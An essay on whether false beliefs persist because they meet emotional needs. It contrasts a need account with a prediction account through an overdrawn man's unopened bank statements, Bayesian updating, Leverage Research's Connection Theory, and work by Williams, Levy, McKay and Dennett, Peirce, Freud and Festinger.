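# Are all beliefs instrumental? Whether false beliefs persist because they meet emotional needs

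## What it means to call a belief instrumental

Calling a belief instrumental means explaining or defending it by what it does for the person who holds it, rather than by its truth. The idea matters most for false beliefs, which people often keep even when the truth would be easy to find. Psychologists and philosophers offer two broad explanations. According to the need account, a false belief persists because holding it meets an emotional need or protects a desire. According to the prediction account, people keep or drop beliefs depending on how well those beliefs predict what happens, and false ones survive because the evidence is weak, expectations are strong or people aren't paying attention.

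A man has not opened a bank statement since the spring. He believes his finances are fine, but he became overdrawn in June. On the need account, he faintly suspects that something is off, and opening a statement might confirm it. Leaving the envelopes shut spares him tension, the discomfort that comes from doubt, conflicting beliefs or a threat to something he wants. On the prediction account, he is working from old information. His salary covered his rent for ten years, his card still works, and few people bother to open a letter when they think they know what is in it.

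*The Ostrich in Us* (2025), a study of bank records that included customers' logins, found that people gave their accounts more attention when they held more cash. Their attention dropped abruptly when the balance went from positive to negative, and dropped further as the overdraft grew. This looks like fear of bad news, though the study explores several explanations.

### Belief, desire and credence

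Philosophers have no agreed definition of belief. Sommer, Musolino and Hemmer explain in *Toward A Cognitive Science Of Beliefs* that many philosophers treat it as an attitude towards a proposition, so that to believe it is raining is to take "it is raining" as true. A desire is a different attitude, which a person can hold towards the same proposition. The man with the drawer believes that his account is above zero and also wants it to be, which is why his case is so hard for an observer to interpret.

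It also matters whether the man really believes that all is well. In *Explaining Social Behavior*, Elster (2007) sets aside "quasi-beliefs", which people entertain without acting on them. Someone may feel sure of winning a large prize and still not spend the money before it arrives. If the man tells his friends that all is well but has quietly cancelled his holiday, he has a quasi-belief at most. Suppose instead that he believes it enough to have booked the holiday.

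Beliefs also come in degrees. A credence is a person's confidence that something is true, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Bayes' rule gives the standard account of how evidence should change it. Write H for a hypothesis and E for a piece of evidence:

p(H | E) = p(E | H) × p(H) / p(E)

The prior, p(H), is the credence in the hypothesis before the evidence came in, and the posterior, p(H | E), is the credence afterwards. The term p(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and p(E) is the evidence's overall probability, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

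Suppose the man's credence that his account is above zero is 0.9, and then a shop declines his card. If he has money, the chance of a decline is, say, 2 per cent, because the terminal might be faulty. If he is overdrawn, the chance is, say, 40 per cent. The probability that he has money and the card is declined is 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018, and the probability that he is overdrawn and the card is declined is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, which add up to 0.058. His credence that his account is above zero should therefore fall to 0.018 / 0.058, or about 0.31, so he should now think he is probably overdrawn.

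If he starts at 0.99 instead, the same arithmetic leaves him at about 0.83. He has handled the evidence just as well as before, but he still holds a false belief with a good deal of confidence, and his wishes have played no part in it. A statement arrives every month whatever the balance, so the arrival of an unopened envelope is equally probable on either hypothesis and should not change his credence.

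Most researchers who use Bayes' rule in psychology treat it as a standard for updating beliefs that actual thinking may approximate, and do not suppose that the brain performs the calculation. Memory can also interfere with updating because, as Sommer and colleagues point out, a person may store a conclusion but lose track of the premises behind it. The person may then keep the conclusion after the facts that supported it have changed. For example, a man may have worked out years ago that he earns more than he spends, and never redone the sum even though his rent has since gone up.

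The formula contains no term for what he wants. The need account adds that his wish to be solvent makes a difference to his belief that the evidence alone would not make. The wish might raise his credence directly, or lead him to treat the declined card as weaker evidence than it is. It could also keep him away from the drawer, so that he never sees the evidence. Psychologists call reasoning motivated when what the reasoner wants to be true shifts its conclusion.

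Not every influence of desire on belief supports the need account. Elster notes that a desire can rationally determine how much effort a person puts into finding something out. If the man would rather watch football than read his post, his preferences explain his ignorance, but the ignorance itself meets no need of his, since he would be equally happy to know.

### Four theses that share a word

At least four different claims go by the name "instrumental":

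1. Belief-forming systems evolved because they helped the organisms that had them.
2. Reasons for belief are practical reasons: a person ought to believe something because believing it would promote that person's aims.
3. Some false beliefs persist because of what they do for the people who hold them.
4. All false beliefs, and all cases of ignorance, persist for that reason.

The need account is the third of these and the universal claim is the fourth. The dispute with the prediction account is over these two. People often bring in the claims about evolution and about reasons, but neither does much to support either side.

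The evolutionary argument starts from the fact that natural selection acts on behaviour. A true belief therefore brings an animal no advantage unless it changes what the animal does, and a false belief may spread if it leads to useful behaviour. Sommer and colleagues give the example of unjustified self-confidence, which could win a person more mates. But a brain that predicts well is also useful, so a defender of the prediction account can accept all of this. A useful system also doesn't have to produce something useful every time. Sommer and colleagues cite the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that a person's belief that he has not recently painted a picture may have no function, even if the process that produced it has one. Similarly, Owens (2013) argues in *Value and Epistemic Normativity* that believing truly might be the function of belief, and there could still be occasions when a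 true belief had nothing to be said for it.

The thesis about reasons belongs to a debate over why anyone ought to believe what the evidence supports. Epistemic instrumentalists answer that doing so promotes our aims. The best-known objection comes from the philosopher Thomas Kelly, who in 2003 gave the example of whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed. Kelly has no interest in the question and no goal that a true belief about it would serve. If he stumbles on strong evidence that Russell was left-handed, he still has reason to believe it, and just as much reason as if he had gone looking for that evidence. Reasons for belief therefore do not seem to depend on what a person wants.

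Instrumentalists mostly reply that a relevant aim exists after all. In *Normativity in cases of Epistemic Indifference*, Müller and Díaz sort these replies by where they locate the aim: in the aims a person ought to have, in the aims of the person's social group, or in future decisions that a false belief might spoil. Mark Schroeder gives a version of the last reply, in which a false belief about the number of Jupiter's moons could lead to further errors until one interferes with buying a pair of shoes. Müller and Díaz also surveyed American adults about cases like Kelly's in two studies. Respondents who accepted the main conditions of the case tended to share his verdict. However, 109 of 189 people in the first survey and 174 of 301 in the second rejected at least one condition, most often because they thought the supposedly indifferent character would prefer a true belief to a false one.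 People seem to find it hard to believe that anyone could be completely indifferent to the truth, even about trivia.

Kelly and his opponents disagree about what a person ought to believe and why, which is a separate question from why the man still thinks he is solvent, since people do not always believe what they ought to. Owens distinguishes the psychological role of belief from its normative role at the outset, and wishful thinking is his example of a case where the two differ. Either view about reasons is compatible with explaining the man's belief by fear or by outdated information. If Kelly is right, the man has a reason to believe whatever his evidence supports, but he may be ignoring that reason because the truth would frighten him. If instrumentalism is right, he ought to find out his balance because he has a holiday to pay for, but he may still be ignorant only because his information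 is old.

The two remaining claims are the need account, that some false beliefs persist because of what they do for people, and the universal claim, that all of them do. The universal claim is much stronger. One well-documented case would establish the need account, but the universal claim would be refuted if even one false belief did nothing for anyone.

The need account has a long history in social psychology, where mid-century researchers proposed that attitudes serve several functions, including protecting self-esteem. A more general recent version, *Why and When Beliefs Change* (2023), proposes that a belief's utility comes from the possible outcomes of holding it. It treats a change of mind as a transaction in which a person compares the utility of the old belief with that of the new one. The outcomes include feelings and material gains, and some depend on the belief being accurate.

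This broad view can include the prediction account, because accurate beliefs are useful too. The man, for example, would benefit from knowing his balance. The need account makes the more specific claim that a false belief persists because it brings relief or protects a desire, so it is more interesting but could more easily be wrong.

### Caused by a desire, sustained by a payoff, or merely pleasant

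A belief can stand in several relations to what a person wants, and these are easy to run together.

In wishful thinking, a desire causes the belief. Elster describes it as a one-step process in which the person ignores the evidence rather than weighing it and then denying it. A belief that starts this way may do its holder no good. *Lecture 26. Microfoundations of ideology* (2008), a set of university lecture notes, gives the example of radical workers in the 1930s who believed that the Soviet Union embodied communist ideals because they wanted it to. The belief may have worked against their interests by making them unwilling to compromise when compromise would have helped them. The notes contrast this with the claim that capitalists think socialism undesirable because thinking so serves their interests, which is meant to explain the belief by its benefit.

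A benefit can also sustain a belief that no desire produced. The man's confidence in his finances may have begun as knowledge, when he read every statement and the figures were good. If the need account is right about him, relief began to sustain the belief later, after the figures had worsened and the evidence alone would no longer have supported it. A belief's origin and persistence need separate explanations, and the need account is about persistence.

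Some beliefs are pleasant without being held for that reason. Suppose a woman checks her bank balance each morning and enjoys seeing that it is healthy. She wants the belief to be true and likes having it, but she holds it because of the figure on the screen, and she would change her mind if the figure dropped. If the bank's website shows the wrong total, her belief is false and comforting, but the comfort still isn't why she holds it. Showing that a false belief is soothing therefore does not show why anyone holds it. Falsehood is not a reliable sign of wishful thinking either, since, as Elster observes, a belief that someone forms out of a wish may turn out to be the one the evidence would have justified, had the person consulted it.

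Strong feelings such as fear or craving can also make it hard to keep the steps of an argument in mind. Elster counts the resulting mistakes as shaped by motivation but not motivated. For example, a man who opens his bank statement in a panic may misread the balance as worse than it is. His panic caused the error, but he had no wish to believe the balance was that bad.

### What a functional explanation has to show

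Saying that the man's belief persists because it spares him tension is a functional explanation, which explains something by its effects. This sounds backwards because causes come before their effects, and Elster thinks most such explanations in the social sciences fail. But they can work for a pattern that recurs or continues, if its earlier effects help to cause it later. For example, a child may first cry because something hurts, then cry more than it otherwise would because crying brings its parents. Similarly, the man's relief when he shuts the drawer in June could help explain why he shuts it in July.

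Pointing to a benefit is therefore not enough. Anthropologists have credited revenge with keeping populations down and enforcing norms. Elster replies that even if revenge has these effects, we can't rule out that they are accidental until someone identifies the feedback by which they keep revenge going. Owens similarly argues that a functional explanation of a belief requires some mechanism connecting the belief's value to its existence.

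*In search of a principled theory of the 'value' of knowledge* points out that nobody can come to believe something just because someone else offers to pay them for it. At most, they can pretend to believe it. So if relief keeps the man's belief in place, it must work less directly than through a conscious decision, for instance by making him a little less inclined to look each time.

For a belief to be instrumental, the feedback that sustains it must also depend on the belief's benefit. According to *Beliefs as Self-Sustaining Networks*, beliefs guide attention and grow out of narrow, local experience, and this process is biased towards replicating itself. For example, a man who is sure he is solvent notices the card that works but not the envelope that might prove him wrong, and what he notices then supports his belief. This loop doesn't depend on the belief comforting him, so the prediction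 account can fully accommodate it.

The two explanations differ in what would happen if the benefit stopped. If relief sustains the belief, the belief should fade once it can no longer bring relief, even though the evidence stays the same. Elster comes close to this test with the example of a woman who feels a lump in her breast and avoids her doctor. He writes that she would have no motive to stay away if she knew of a painless, costless treatment that was certain to work.

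In one version for the man with the drawer, his sister comes into money and arranges for the bank to automatically clear whatever debt each of her brothers had at the end of last month. She tells them she has no idea who owes what. The man has learned nothing about last month's balance, and because any debt is cleared automatically, he has no new practical reason to look it up. The only change is that a debt would no longer hurt him. If fear of debt was keeping his belief in place, he should now find it easier to admit that he was probably overdrawn, and he might even open the drawer. On the prediction account, his credence about last month should stay the same.

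A belief that stops bringing relief might take a while to fade. In laboratory experiments, animals that press a lever for rewards give up sooner once the rewards stop if every press had been rewarded than if rewards had come at irregular intervals. It is unclear how far this finding applies to beliefs. But if relief reinforces beliefs even roughly as food reinforces lever pressing, a belief that brought relief only occasionally could last for some time after the relief stopped. A fair test would need to compare people whose belief stopped bringing relief with people whose belief still did.

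If the man's belief does not change, a defender of the need account can reply that perhaps he feared the shame of having let things slide rather than the debt, and his sister's money does nothing about the shame. This reply is reasonable as long as it comes with its own test, such as whether he still holds the belief after learning that all his brothers were overdrawn too and nobody thinks less of them. If the defender can always name another need after seeing the result, no result could count against the account, and the claim that the payoff sustains the belief would no longer predict anything about the man.

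## The argument that every false belief serves a need

No collection of examples could establish the universal claim, because however many comforting falsehoods a psychologist finds, the next one might comfort nobody. The claim needs a general argument, and a tempting one goes as follows:

1. Beliefs cause feelings directly, apart from any action they lead to.
2. Minds tend to keep states that reduce distress.
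3. The evidence that would correct a false belief is usually within reach.
4. So something other than missing evidence holds the false belief in place.
5. That something is a need.

The man with the unopened bank statements fits every premise. Knowing his balance would upset him, leaving the drawer shut spares him the upset, and the statements are only a few feet from his chair. But the premises are about what minds tend to do and what evidence is usually available. Even if they were all true, they could show only that false beliefs often serve a need, not that every false belief does.

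### Feelings and relief

Some beliefs cause feelings. Someone who learns of a debt feels bad before doing anything about it. Economists use the term "belief-based utility" for the satisfaction or distress that comes from holding a belief, apart from any action it guides. But many beliefs cause no feeling. A woman may think that the staircase at her dentist's has fourteen steps when it has fifteen, and neither number would cheer or upset her.

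The idea that minds keep whatever reduces distress is harder to defend as a general rule. People do return to soothing thoughts, but they also lie awake worrying. Evolution gives no reason to expect minds to favour comfort, either. The psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett warn in *The evolution of misbelief* (2009) against confusing happiness with genetic fitness. Natural selection will favour a life of pain and hardship if it leaves more surviving grandchildren.

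Relief also can't sustain a belief by itself. In *The Marketplace of Rationalizations*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2022) argues that people can believe only what they can find rationalisations for. George Ainslie, in a commentary on McKay and Dennett, similarly thinks that wishes alone have little effect. Someone who is anxious about their health can't just decide to feel well, and needs to base the belief on something beyond their control, such as a pill from a doctor. If the man's card had been declined every day since June, he would have a hard time believing he was solvent, however much he wanted to.

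### Whether the evidence is within reach

The premise about evidence seems plausible largely because of the examples people choose. The philosopher Neil Levy's book *Bad Beliefs* is about beliefs such as climate change denial. According to a review of the book, *Believing badly ain't so bad*, Levy's working definition covers unjustified beliefs that conflict with those of the relevant authorities, and that people hold even though better evidence is widely available or they know the authorities disagree. The evidence is within reach in these cases because Levy chose cases where it is. People with false beliefs don't always have such evidence, and for most of history nobody could have looked up the age of the Earth.

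People may also have no reason to look for evidence that is available to them. Someone who wrongly thinks the chemist closes at six considers the matter settled and will not ring to check. Different people may also encounter different evidence. Levy (2024), in *Believing in Shmeliefs*, gives the example of people who think the Covid vaccine does more harm than good. They may have heard this from the small minority of genuine experts who say so, and regard the other experts as compromised. Levy (2023), in *It's Our Epistemic Environment, Not Our Attitude Toward Truth, That Matters*, argues that people who accept falsehoods generally respect the truth as much as anyone else.

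### From available evidence to a need

Even if the evidence is in plain view, a need is only one possible explanation for why the person is still wrong. The person may have started out very confident, like the man whose credence fell only from 0.99 to 0.83 when a shop declined his card. Or the person may never have stopped to think. The host of the podcast Preposterous Universe explains in the episode *Gordon Pennycook on Unthinkingness, Conspiracies, and What to Do About Them* (2025) that people can either judge a claim instantly, by whether it feels right or fits their views, or ask about its sources and reasons. Pennycook, a psychologist, puts much of the blame for false beliefs on people's failure to ask.

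People may also fail to retain what they learn from experience. In a paper included in *Inside the mind*, National Affairs' round-up of research abstracts, Stav Atir and Nicholas Epley attribute people's excessive pessimism about talking to strangers to unstable updating. This pessimism offers people little comfort.

The argument also depends on the assumption that people would give up a false belief unless something sustained it. Williams disagrees and thinks true beliefs are the ones that need explaining, because people have been wrong about most things for most of history. *Why do People Believe False Things?* (2024), a blog post about his argument, compares this to explaining wealth rather than poverty. Poverty has been the norm for most of history, and countries become rich only under special conditions such as the rule of law and competitive markets.

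If so, a false belief about a remote subject can persist without anything sustaining it, until something changes it. This reply is less convincing in the case of the man with the drawer, who used to know his balance and receives the correct figure every month.

### Connection Theory

Geoff Anders, the founder of the research group Leverage Research, worked out an unusually bold version of the need account, which he called Connection Theory. The group studied the mind through introspection between 2012 and 2019, and Leverage (2024) published a summary of the work, with Anders as its author. The summary gives six rules, most of them reformulated from Connection Theory:

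1. People's beliefs change so as to explain their sensations. The beliefs become more coherent with one another, but only locally, and only where the person is paying attention.
2. People always believe that their basic goals will be achieved.
3. People's basic goals do not change.
4. People have exactly those concepts that their beliefs include.
5. What people expect to happen determines how they act.
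6. Whatever people intend is part of what they are attending to.

The rule about sensations is close to the prediction account. The rule that involves needs is that people always believe they will achieve their basic goals. A basic goal is something a person wants for its own sake, such as social acceptance.

Suppose that one of the man's basic goals is to keep his brothers' respect, and that he thinks they would despise him for being in debt. If he accepted that he was overdrawn, he would have to believe he was going to lose their respect, which he cannot do if the theory is right. So he must either go on thinking he is solvent or find another way to believe he will keep their respect, perhaps by deciding that they are more forgiving than he had thought. The theory therefore predicts that he should find it easier to admit the debt if someone shows him that his brothers would respect him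 anyway.

Anders does not, however, trace every error to a basic goal. He names three causes of irrational belief, by which he means belief that departs from the most coherent response to all of a person's evidence:

- **Constraint** comes from the need to believe that basic goals will be achieved.
- **Entrenchment** comes from the fact that beliefs adjust only to other beliefs nearby. Someone may hold several mistaken beliefs about diet that support one another, for example, so that changing any one of them alone would create a conflict with the rest.
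- **Inattention** means that the person has not attended to the matter, so the belief has not changed.

Of the causes Anders gives for false beliefs, only constraint is a need, so his theory does not imply that every false belief serves one. He adds that it would take an empirical study to find out how often each cause is responsible.

A defender could argue that needs also direct attention, so inattention is itself a form of constraint. Leverage's researchers catalogued many mental habits that redirect attention, as well as beliefs that it would be bad to know one's own beliefs. But they never agreed on what governs attention in general.

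A more serious problem is how the researchers gathered their evidence. They asked people to name an action they took, then what was good about it, then what was good about that, until they reached something that looked like a basic goal. They charted the answers, with 150 to 950 entries per chart. To test whether someone believed a sentence, they asked the person to say it while intending to tell the truth. They took saying it easily as a sign of belief, and hesitating or shrugging as a sign of its absence. They then tried to change a belief and checked whether the person's reports and behaviour changed as the chart predicted.

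Asking people what is good about an action prompts them to name a benefit, whether or not that benefit is why they do it. Leverage's own researchers drew the charts, carried out the interventions and judged the results, and the summary describes no comparison group. Anders also reports that some researchers learned to read other people's beliefs by touch, and later without touch, and that investigators could change what a person reported just by changing their own intention. If this is true, the investigators may have been producing the answers they found, and if it isn't, there is reason to doubt the group's standards of evidence.

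Anders concedes that nobody should expect the earlier data to provide solid enough evidence, and he invites other researchers to repeat the work. But he also tells them that they will come across apparent counterexamples, and that a brief examination will show these are not real ones.

### The exchange on LessWrong

A psychology undergraduate had raised similar worries in 2012 in a critique of Connection Theory posted on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality. The theory's most detailed evidence at the time came from two charts Anders had made, one of himself and one of a friend. He had derived 60 predictions from them and tested 22. By his count, 16 came true, 5 were too difficult to confirm, and 1 was false, which he attributed to an error in the chart.

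Sixteen out of 22 is weaker evidence than it may sound, because Anders was the theorist, the chart-maker and one of the two subjects, and because 38 predictions remained untested. Blaming the single failure on the chart may have been fair, but it raises the same problem as naming a new need after seeing the result.

Anders had also gone through the beliefs of seven people, and said he could always explain them either as a rational response to evidence or as something the person needed to believe. This is weak support, because the two explanations together could cover almost any belief. A researcher can look for a need behind a belief that looks irrational and, if none turns up, look again for evidence that might have misled the person.

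Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, joined the discussion by recounting an earlier conversation with Anders, though he warned that his recollection might contain major inaccuracies. He remembered Anders telling him that people change their beliefs so they can believe their desires will be fulfilled. Yudkowsky thought he might have replied that a mother can believe her child has cancer. He couldn't recall how Anders answered.

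The example refutes the simple idea that people believe whatever they want to be true. Anders's rule is harder to refute, because the mother may believe that her child will recover, or the illness may not threaten her basic goals. But the rule then permits almost any belief about the illness. To test it, someone would have to write down the mother's basic goals in advance and say which beliefs they exclude. If she wanted above all for her child to live, and became certain that the child would die, the rule would be false.

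Yudkowsky mainly wanted to know what the theory predicted that existing cognitive science did not. Anders replied that he could not derive simple generalisations about human beings, but could derive predictions about a particular person from that person's chart.

He gave the example of his own habit of reading news sites when he should have been working, which had taken up one to three hours a day for at least two years. From his chart, he predicted that he would stop if he found another way to learn about the world that didn't interfere with his other goals. He made the change in January 2009 and stopped reading the sites during work time.

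Anders acknowledged that willpower could also explain this. Commenters objected that any good psychologist looks for what a person gains from a habit, and that a detailed model of one individual predicts better than a generic one whether or not Connection Theory is true. The example is also about a habit, so it isn't evidence that a false belief persisted because Anders needed it.

Leverage's main researcher on the theory agreed in the same discussion that the existing documents did not make a persuasive case, and said that the real testing had not begun. The researcher did defend the theory against the charge that it ignored ordinary biases. One such bias is that people will give about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. The researcher argued that saving birds does little for most people's basic goals, so they probably give to gain social acceptance, and the credit they get does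 not grow with the number of birds. Asking people to give in secret could test this explanation, but the researcher offered it as only one of several that the theory would allow.

The researcher did not think Connection Theory was literally true. A commenter quoted Anders as saying that he believed it was false and cared about how useful it was. A theory like this could be useful even if it were false. For example, a coach might do well to ask what every bad habit does for a client, even if some habits do nothing. The theory's usefulness would therefore not support the claim that every false belief serves a need. By 2024, Anders was writing that the researchers had found no violations of their rules.

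### Errors with nothing at stake

A man in Leeds has believed for thirty years that Sydney is the capital of Australia. He has heard of Sydney far more often than Canberra, he has no plans to go there, and the subject has never come up. When a friend corrects him, he says "Oh, is it?" and believes her.

A need can explain his mistake only if believing that Sydney is Australia's capital does something for him that believing it is Canberra would not. If he likes to think of himself as well informed, the correct belief would serve him just as well, and it would also help him in a quiz. If he has the preference for truth that many of Müller and Díaz's respondents took for granted, his mistake slightly frustrates that preference.

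People can also make errors in reasoning that serve no need. Suppose that 85 per cent of a city's taxis are green and 15 per cent are blue. A witness who identifies the colour correctly 80 per cent of the time says that the taxi in an accident was blue. The probability that a taxi is blue and the witness calls it blue is 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12. The probability that it is green and the witness calls it blue is 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17. The probability that the taxi was blue is therefore 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.17), or about 0.41.

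Someone who answers "80 per cent" has ignored how rare blue taxis are, a mistake that psychologists call base-rate neglect. No one has an emotional stake in the colour of an imaginary taxi. When the puzzle is about a positive test for a rare disease, the same mistake makes people overestimate their chance of being ill. People make the error because of how the problem is structured, whether or not they welcome the answer.

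Everyday ideas about physics provide more cases. In their commentary on McKay and Dennett, Marco Bertamini and Roberto Casati describe how people accept cast shadows that would require light to bend round corners, and regard an artificial pendulum motion as natural. When asked how the water lies in a tilted glass, waitresses make larger errors than housewives. Bertamini and Casati suggest that waitresses' work has trained them to attend to the glass itself, which matters in their job but makes it harder to judge the water against the wider surroundings.

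A defender of the universal claim might look for a hidden need behind each of these mistakes, but they must give some reason, other than the claim itself, to think the need exists. Without such a reason, the man in Leeds is enough to refute the claim, because it is supposed to hold in every case.

### Social rewards and evolutionary advantages

The claim might still hold if "need" covered more than emotional relief. In Cardiff University's *The Social Roots of Irrationality* (2022), Williams argues that the traditional focus on protecting the ego and producing reassurance is largely mistaken, and that many bad beliefs come from social incentives. People are drawn to beliefs they would benefit from spreading, such as flattering views of themselves or their group, and to beliefs that display their loyalty. A belief could therefore persist even if it makes its holder miserable, as long as it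 keeps them in good standing with friends.

One objection is that friends can only hear what a person says, not see what the person believes, so pretending to hold a belief should work as well as holding it. One answer, proposed by the biologist Robert Trivers, is that people deceive others more convincingly if they have deceived themselves first. McKay and Dennett know of no direct evidence for this, and they describe a preliminary study by McKay and colleagues that suggests the opposite. Strangers met briefly and then played a game in pairs, in which they could cooperate or cheat. Players could double the stakes with one partner, and they were less likely to choose people who scored high on a measure of self-deception.

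Williams, as Levy summarises him, argues instead that a group may adopt an absurd claim because outsiders find it absurd. Members who publicly commit to it damage their reputation outside the group, which makes it harder for them to leave. For this to work, they have to treat the claim as a real belief in many situations, so it will function much like one.

The social account does not show that every false belief serves a need, and Williams does not offer it as proof of that. The man in Leeds, for example, has no audience for his views on Australian cities, so social rewards do not explain them. Williams grants that people are sometimes mistaken because someone deceived them, they had limited information or they made an error in thinking. In *Socially adaptive belief*, he says that social rewards "sometimes" shape beliefs. *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical* criticises theories of this kind for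 neglecting the other mechanisms of belief; only one mechanism is cynical in this way.

An evolutionary benefit seems more promising, since it could exist without anyone noticing it. McKay and Dennett looked for false beliefs that were adaptive in themselves. They did not count a belief just because the system that produced it was useful. A smoke detector that often goes off by mistake may be better than one that misses fires, but the false alarms are still a nuisance, and a detector that caught every fire without them would be better. Many false beliefs may be like false alarms, side effects of a system that avoids worse errors.

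McKay and Dennett considered delusions, religious beliefs and self-deception, but concluded that only positive illusions met their standard. These are unrealistically favourable beliefs about oneself, one's prospects or the people one loves. One study they cite followed gay men in the late 1980s who had been diagnosed with AIDS about a year earlier. Men who scored high on realistic acceptance of death typically died nine months sooner than men who scored low, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, symptoms and self-reported health. Some men may still have accepted death because they could tell they were declining in ways the measures missed. But if optimism did prolong the other men's lives, it is a good example of a false belief that benefits its holder.

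*Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief* (McKay and Dennett, 2009) replies to commentators who doubted that there was any convincing case of adaptive misbelief, and to others who thought such cases were obvious and widespread. McKay and Dennett take a position between the two, which is still far from the view that every false belief is adaptive. Even if a false belief gave a person's ancestors an advantage, that would not show that it meets any need the person has now.

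### Saved effort, and when the claim can no longer be false

The defender could also count saved effort as a need. Pascal Boyer, in another commentary on McKay and Dennett, argues that many failures of memory are efficient. Keeping track of where every piece of information came from may take too much effort, so people come to remember experiencing things they only heard about. People who have changed their minds also often misremember what they used to think, perhaps because they have little use for a record of abandoned opinions.

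This could well explain why memory works as it does, but it is much less helpful in defending the claim that every false belief serves a need. Suppose the man in Leeds goes on believing that Sydney is Australia's capital because looking it up would be a bother. It would be just as much of a bother if he believed the capital was Melbourne, or correctly believed it was Canberra, so the effort he saves explains why he doesn't check but not why he is wrong.

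If "need" means emotional relief, the claim that every false belief serves a need can be tested, and the man in Leeds shows that it is false. It is also false if "need" includes approval from other people, or survival and reproduction, because some false beliefs bring none of these. But anyone who has not revised a belief has saved the effort of revising it. If saving that effort counts as a need, then every persistent false belief serves a need by definition, and no observation could count against the claim. The same reasoning applies to every true belief that a person has kept, so it can't distinguish the man who wrongly thinks he is solvent from the woman who knows she is.

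### Whether strange professed beliefs are beliefs

The need account looks most convincing for beliefs like flat-Earthism, where the contrary evidence is overwhelming and the people who ignore it seem to enjoy the company and excitement. Some philosophers reply that many of these people don't believe what they profess. *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition* calls these philosophers "splitters", because they separate such attitudes from ordinary belief, and their opponents "lumpers".

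Sebastian Dieguez thinks that almost everyone who claims to believe in a flat Earth is more like a fan of the idea. Levy calls this kind of attitude a "shmelief", an imagining that a person mistakes for a belief. Neil Van Leeuwen takes a related view of religion. According to Levy (2017), he holds that religious attitudes are less vulnerable to evidence than mundane beliefs, and that any apparent response to evidence is best understood as a kind of imaginative play. He also points to two studies of behaviour. In one, Christians bid more in charity auctions on Sundays than on other days. In the other, people were far more willing to pray for a cancer to go into remission than for a severed leg to grow back.

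If playing at a belief is different from holding it, some of the examples often used to support the argument that every false belief serves a need don't support it. Someone who plays at being a flat-Earther may do so for fun or friendship, but they have no false belief for those needs to sustain.

Levy accepts that shmeliefs exist but thinks there are far fewer of them than Dieguez and Van Leeuwen suppose, because many people who report strange beliefs are being insincere rather than mistaking an imagining for a belief. When Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people unlabelled photographs of the crowds at Donald Trump's and Barack Obama's inaugurations, 15 per cent of self-reported Trump voters picked Trump's as the larger, although it was visibly smaller. They were probably showing support for Trump. Other respondents answer as a joke, or make up an opinion because they were asked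 for one.

Levy also thinks that the splitters mistake the effects of a belief's content for the effects of a special attitude. Many people believe in evolution but understand it only vaguely, so the belief affects little of what they do and they fail to notice when other claims conflict with it. It is still a genuine belief, just as a crude treasure map is still a map. The same may be true of a layperson's belief in the Trinity.

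Dieguez, and Van Leeuwen in his earlier work, treated reliance on special authorities as a further sign that an attitude is not a belief. Levy replies that people rely on authorities for much of what they most need to know. A patient who accepts a doctor's diagnosis believes it, and would stop believing it if they learned that the doctor had mixed up the X-rays.

These objections imply that many strange beliefs are beliefs after all, but not that they serve a need. If someone believes a conspiracy theory because people they trust told them it is true, that testimony may be enough to explain the belief.

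When shmeliefs do occur, Levy thinks they usually begin as a game. People start to play at uncovering a plot because it is fun and casts them as heroes, and they gradually forget that they are playing. If they ask themselves whether they really believe in the plot, they think of a more modest claim that they do believe, such as that drug companies have manipulated trials, and feel reassured. The game can also protect an ordinary false belief. Someone absorbed in imagining a worldwide conspiracy of climate scientists may never examine their genuine belief that climate change is no threat. The belief itself need not bring any comfort, because they enjoy the game and give it their attention.

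## How relief from tension could keep a belief in place

Some false beliefs serve no need, but others might. Anyone who thinks these persist because they meet a need has to explain how relief from tension could keep them in place. Writers have described several kinds of tension and disagree about what relieves it.

### Doubt, helplessness and inconsistency

In *The Fixation of Belief*, the American philosopher Charles Peirce (1877) compared doubt to the irritation of a nerve. He described it as an uneasy state that people struggle to escape, and belief as a calm one that they want to keep. The struggle ends as soon as a person reaches a firm opinion, true or false, so Peirce concluded that the only aim of inquiry is to settle opinion.

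Peirce used the term "method of tenacity" for settling an opinion by repeating it and avoiding anything that might disturb it. A friend once begged him not to read a certain newspaper in case it turned him against free trade. Peirce saw the method's appeal, since a steady faith brings peace of mind, but he thought it would fail in practice. People who use it keep meeting others who disagree, and eventually it occurs to them that those opinions may be as good as their own.

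On this view, having an answer brings relief, so an unwelcome answer should work as well as a welcome one. If the man with the unopened bank statements is uneasy because he doesn't know his balance, he could end the unease by opening the latest one. The discomfort of doubt can explain why people cling to what they already believe, but not why they prefer a pleasant belief to an unpleasant one.

Sigmund Freud's *The Future of an Illusion* (1927) does try to explain that preference. Freud thought that religion is a response to the helplessness people feel in the face of nature, fate and death. Adults who still find the world dangerous look to a divine father for protection, as a frightened child looks to a human one. Freud called a belief an illusion when a wish plays a large part in motivating it. An illusion may turn out to be true, and his example was a poor girl who believes that a prince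 will come and marry her. For Freud, the content of the belief matters, because fear of death goes away only if the believer expects to be looked after.

The psychologist Leon Festinger, in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957), traced tension to conflict between thoughts. *Cognitive Dissonance*, a textbook chapter by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, illustrates the theory with Paul, who speaks out against cruelty to animals while eating a steak. His thought "I care about animals" conflicts with "I eat meat, which makes animals suffer", and this makes him uncomfortable. He could give up meat or persuade himself that ethical farming does animals no real harm. Either should bring relief by making his thoughts consistent.

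A frightening belief can also make thoughts fit together. After an earthquake in India in 1934, people who had felt the shock but seen no damage spread rumours that worse disasters were on the way. Festinger suggested that they were already afraid, could see nothing to be afraid of, and took up rumours that made sense of the fear. If they had wanted comfort, as Freud's theory implies, they should have spread reassuring rumours.

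The man with the drawer could be feeling any of these tensions. If his sister opened the envelopes and told him he was £900 overdrawn, his doubt would end, but his fear of debt would get worse. He may also have felt a conflict between thinking of himself as careful with money and ignoring his post. The news might sharpen that conflict, or he might resolve it by deciding he was never careful. So anyone who says tension keeps his belief in place needs to say which tension they mean.

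### How dismissing a thought becomes a habit

Suppose it is fear of debt. The mechanism would then work like this:

1. An envelope from the bank arrives, and the man wonders whether he is overdrawn.
2. The thought makes him anxious.
3. He puts the envelope in the drawer and turns on the football.
4. The anxiety fades.
5. When the next envelope arrives, he is a little quicker to put it away.

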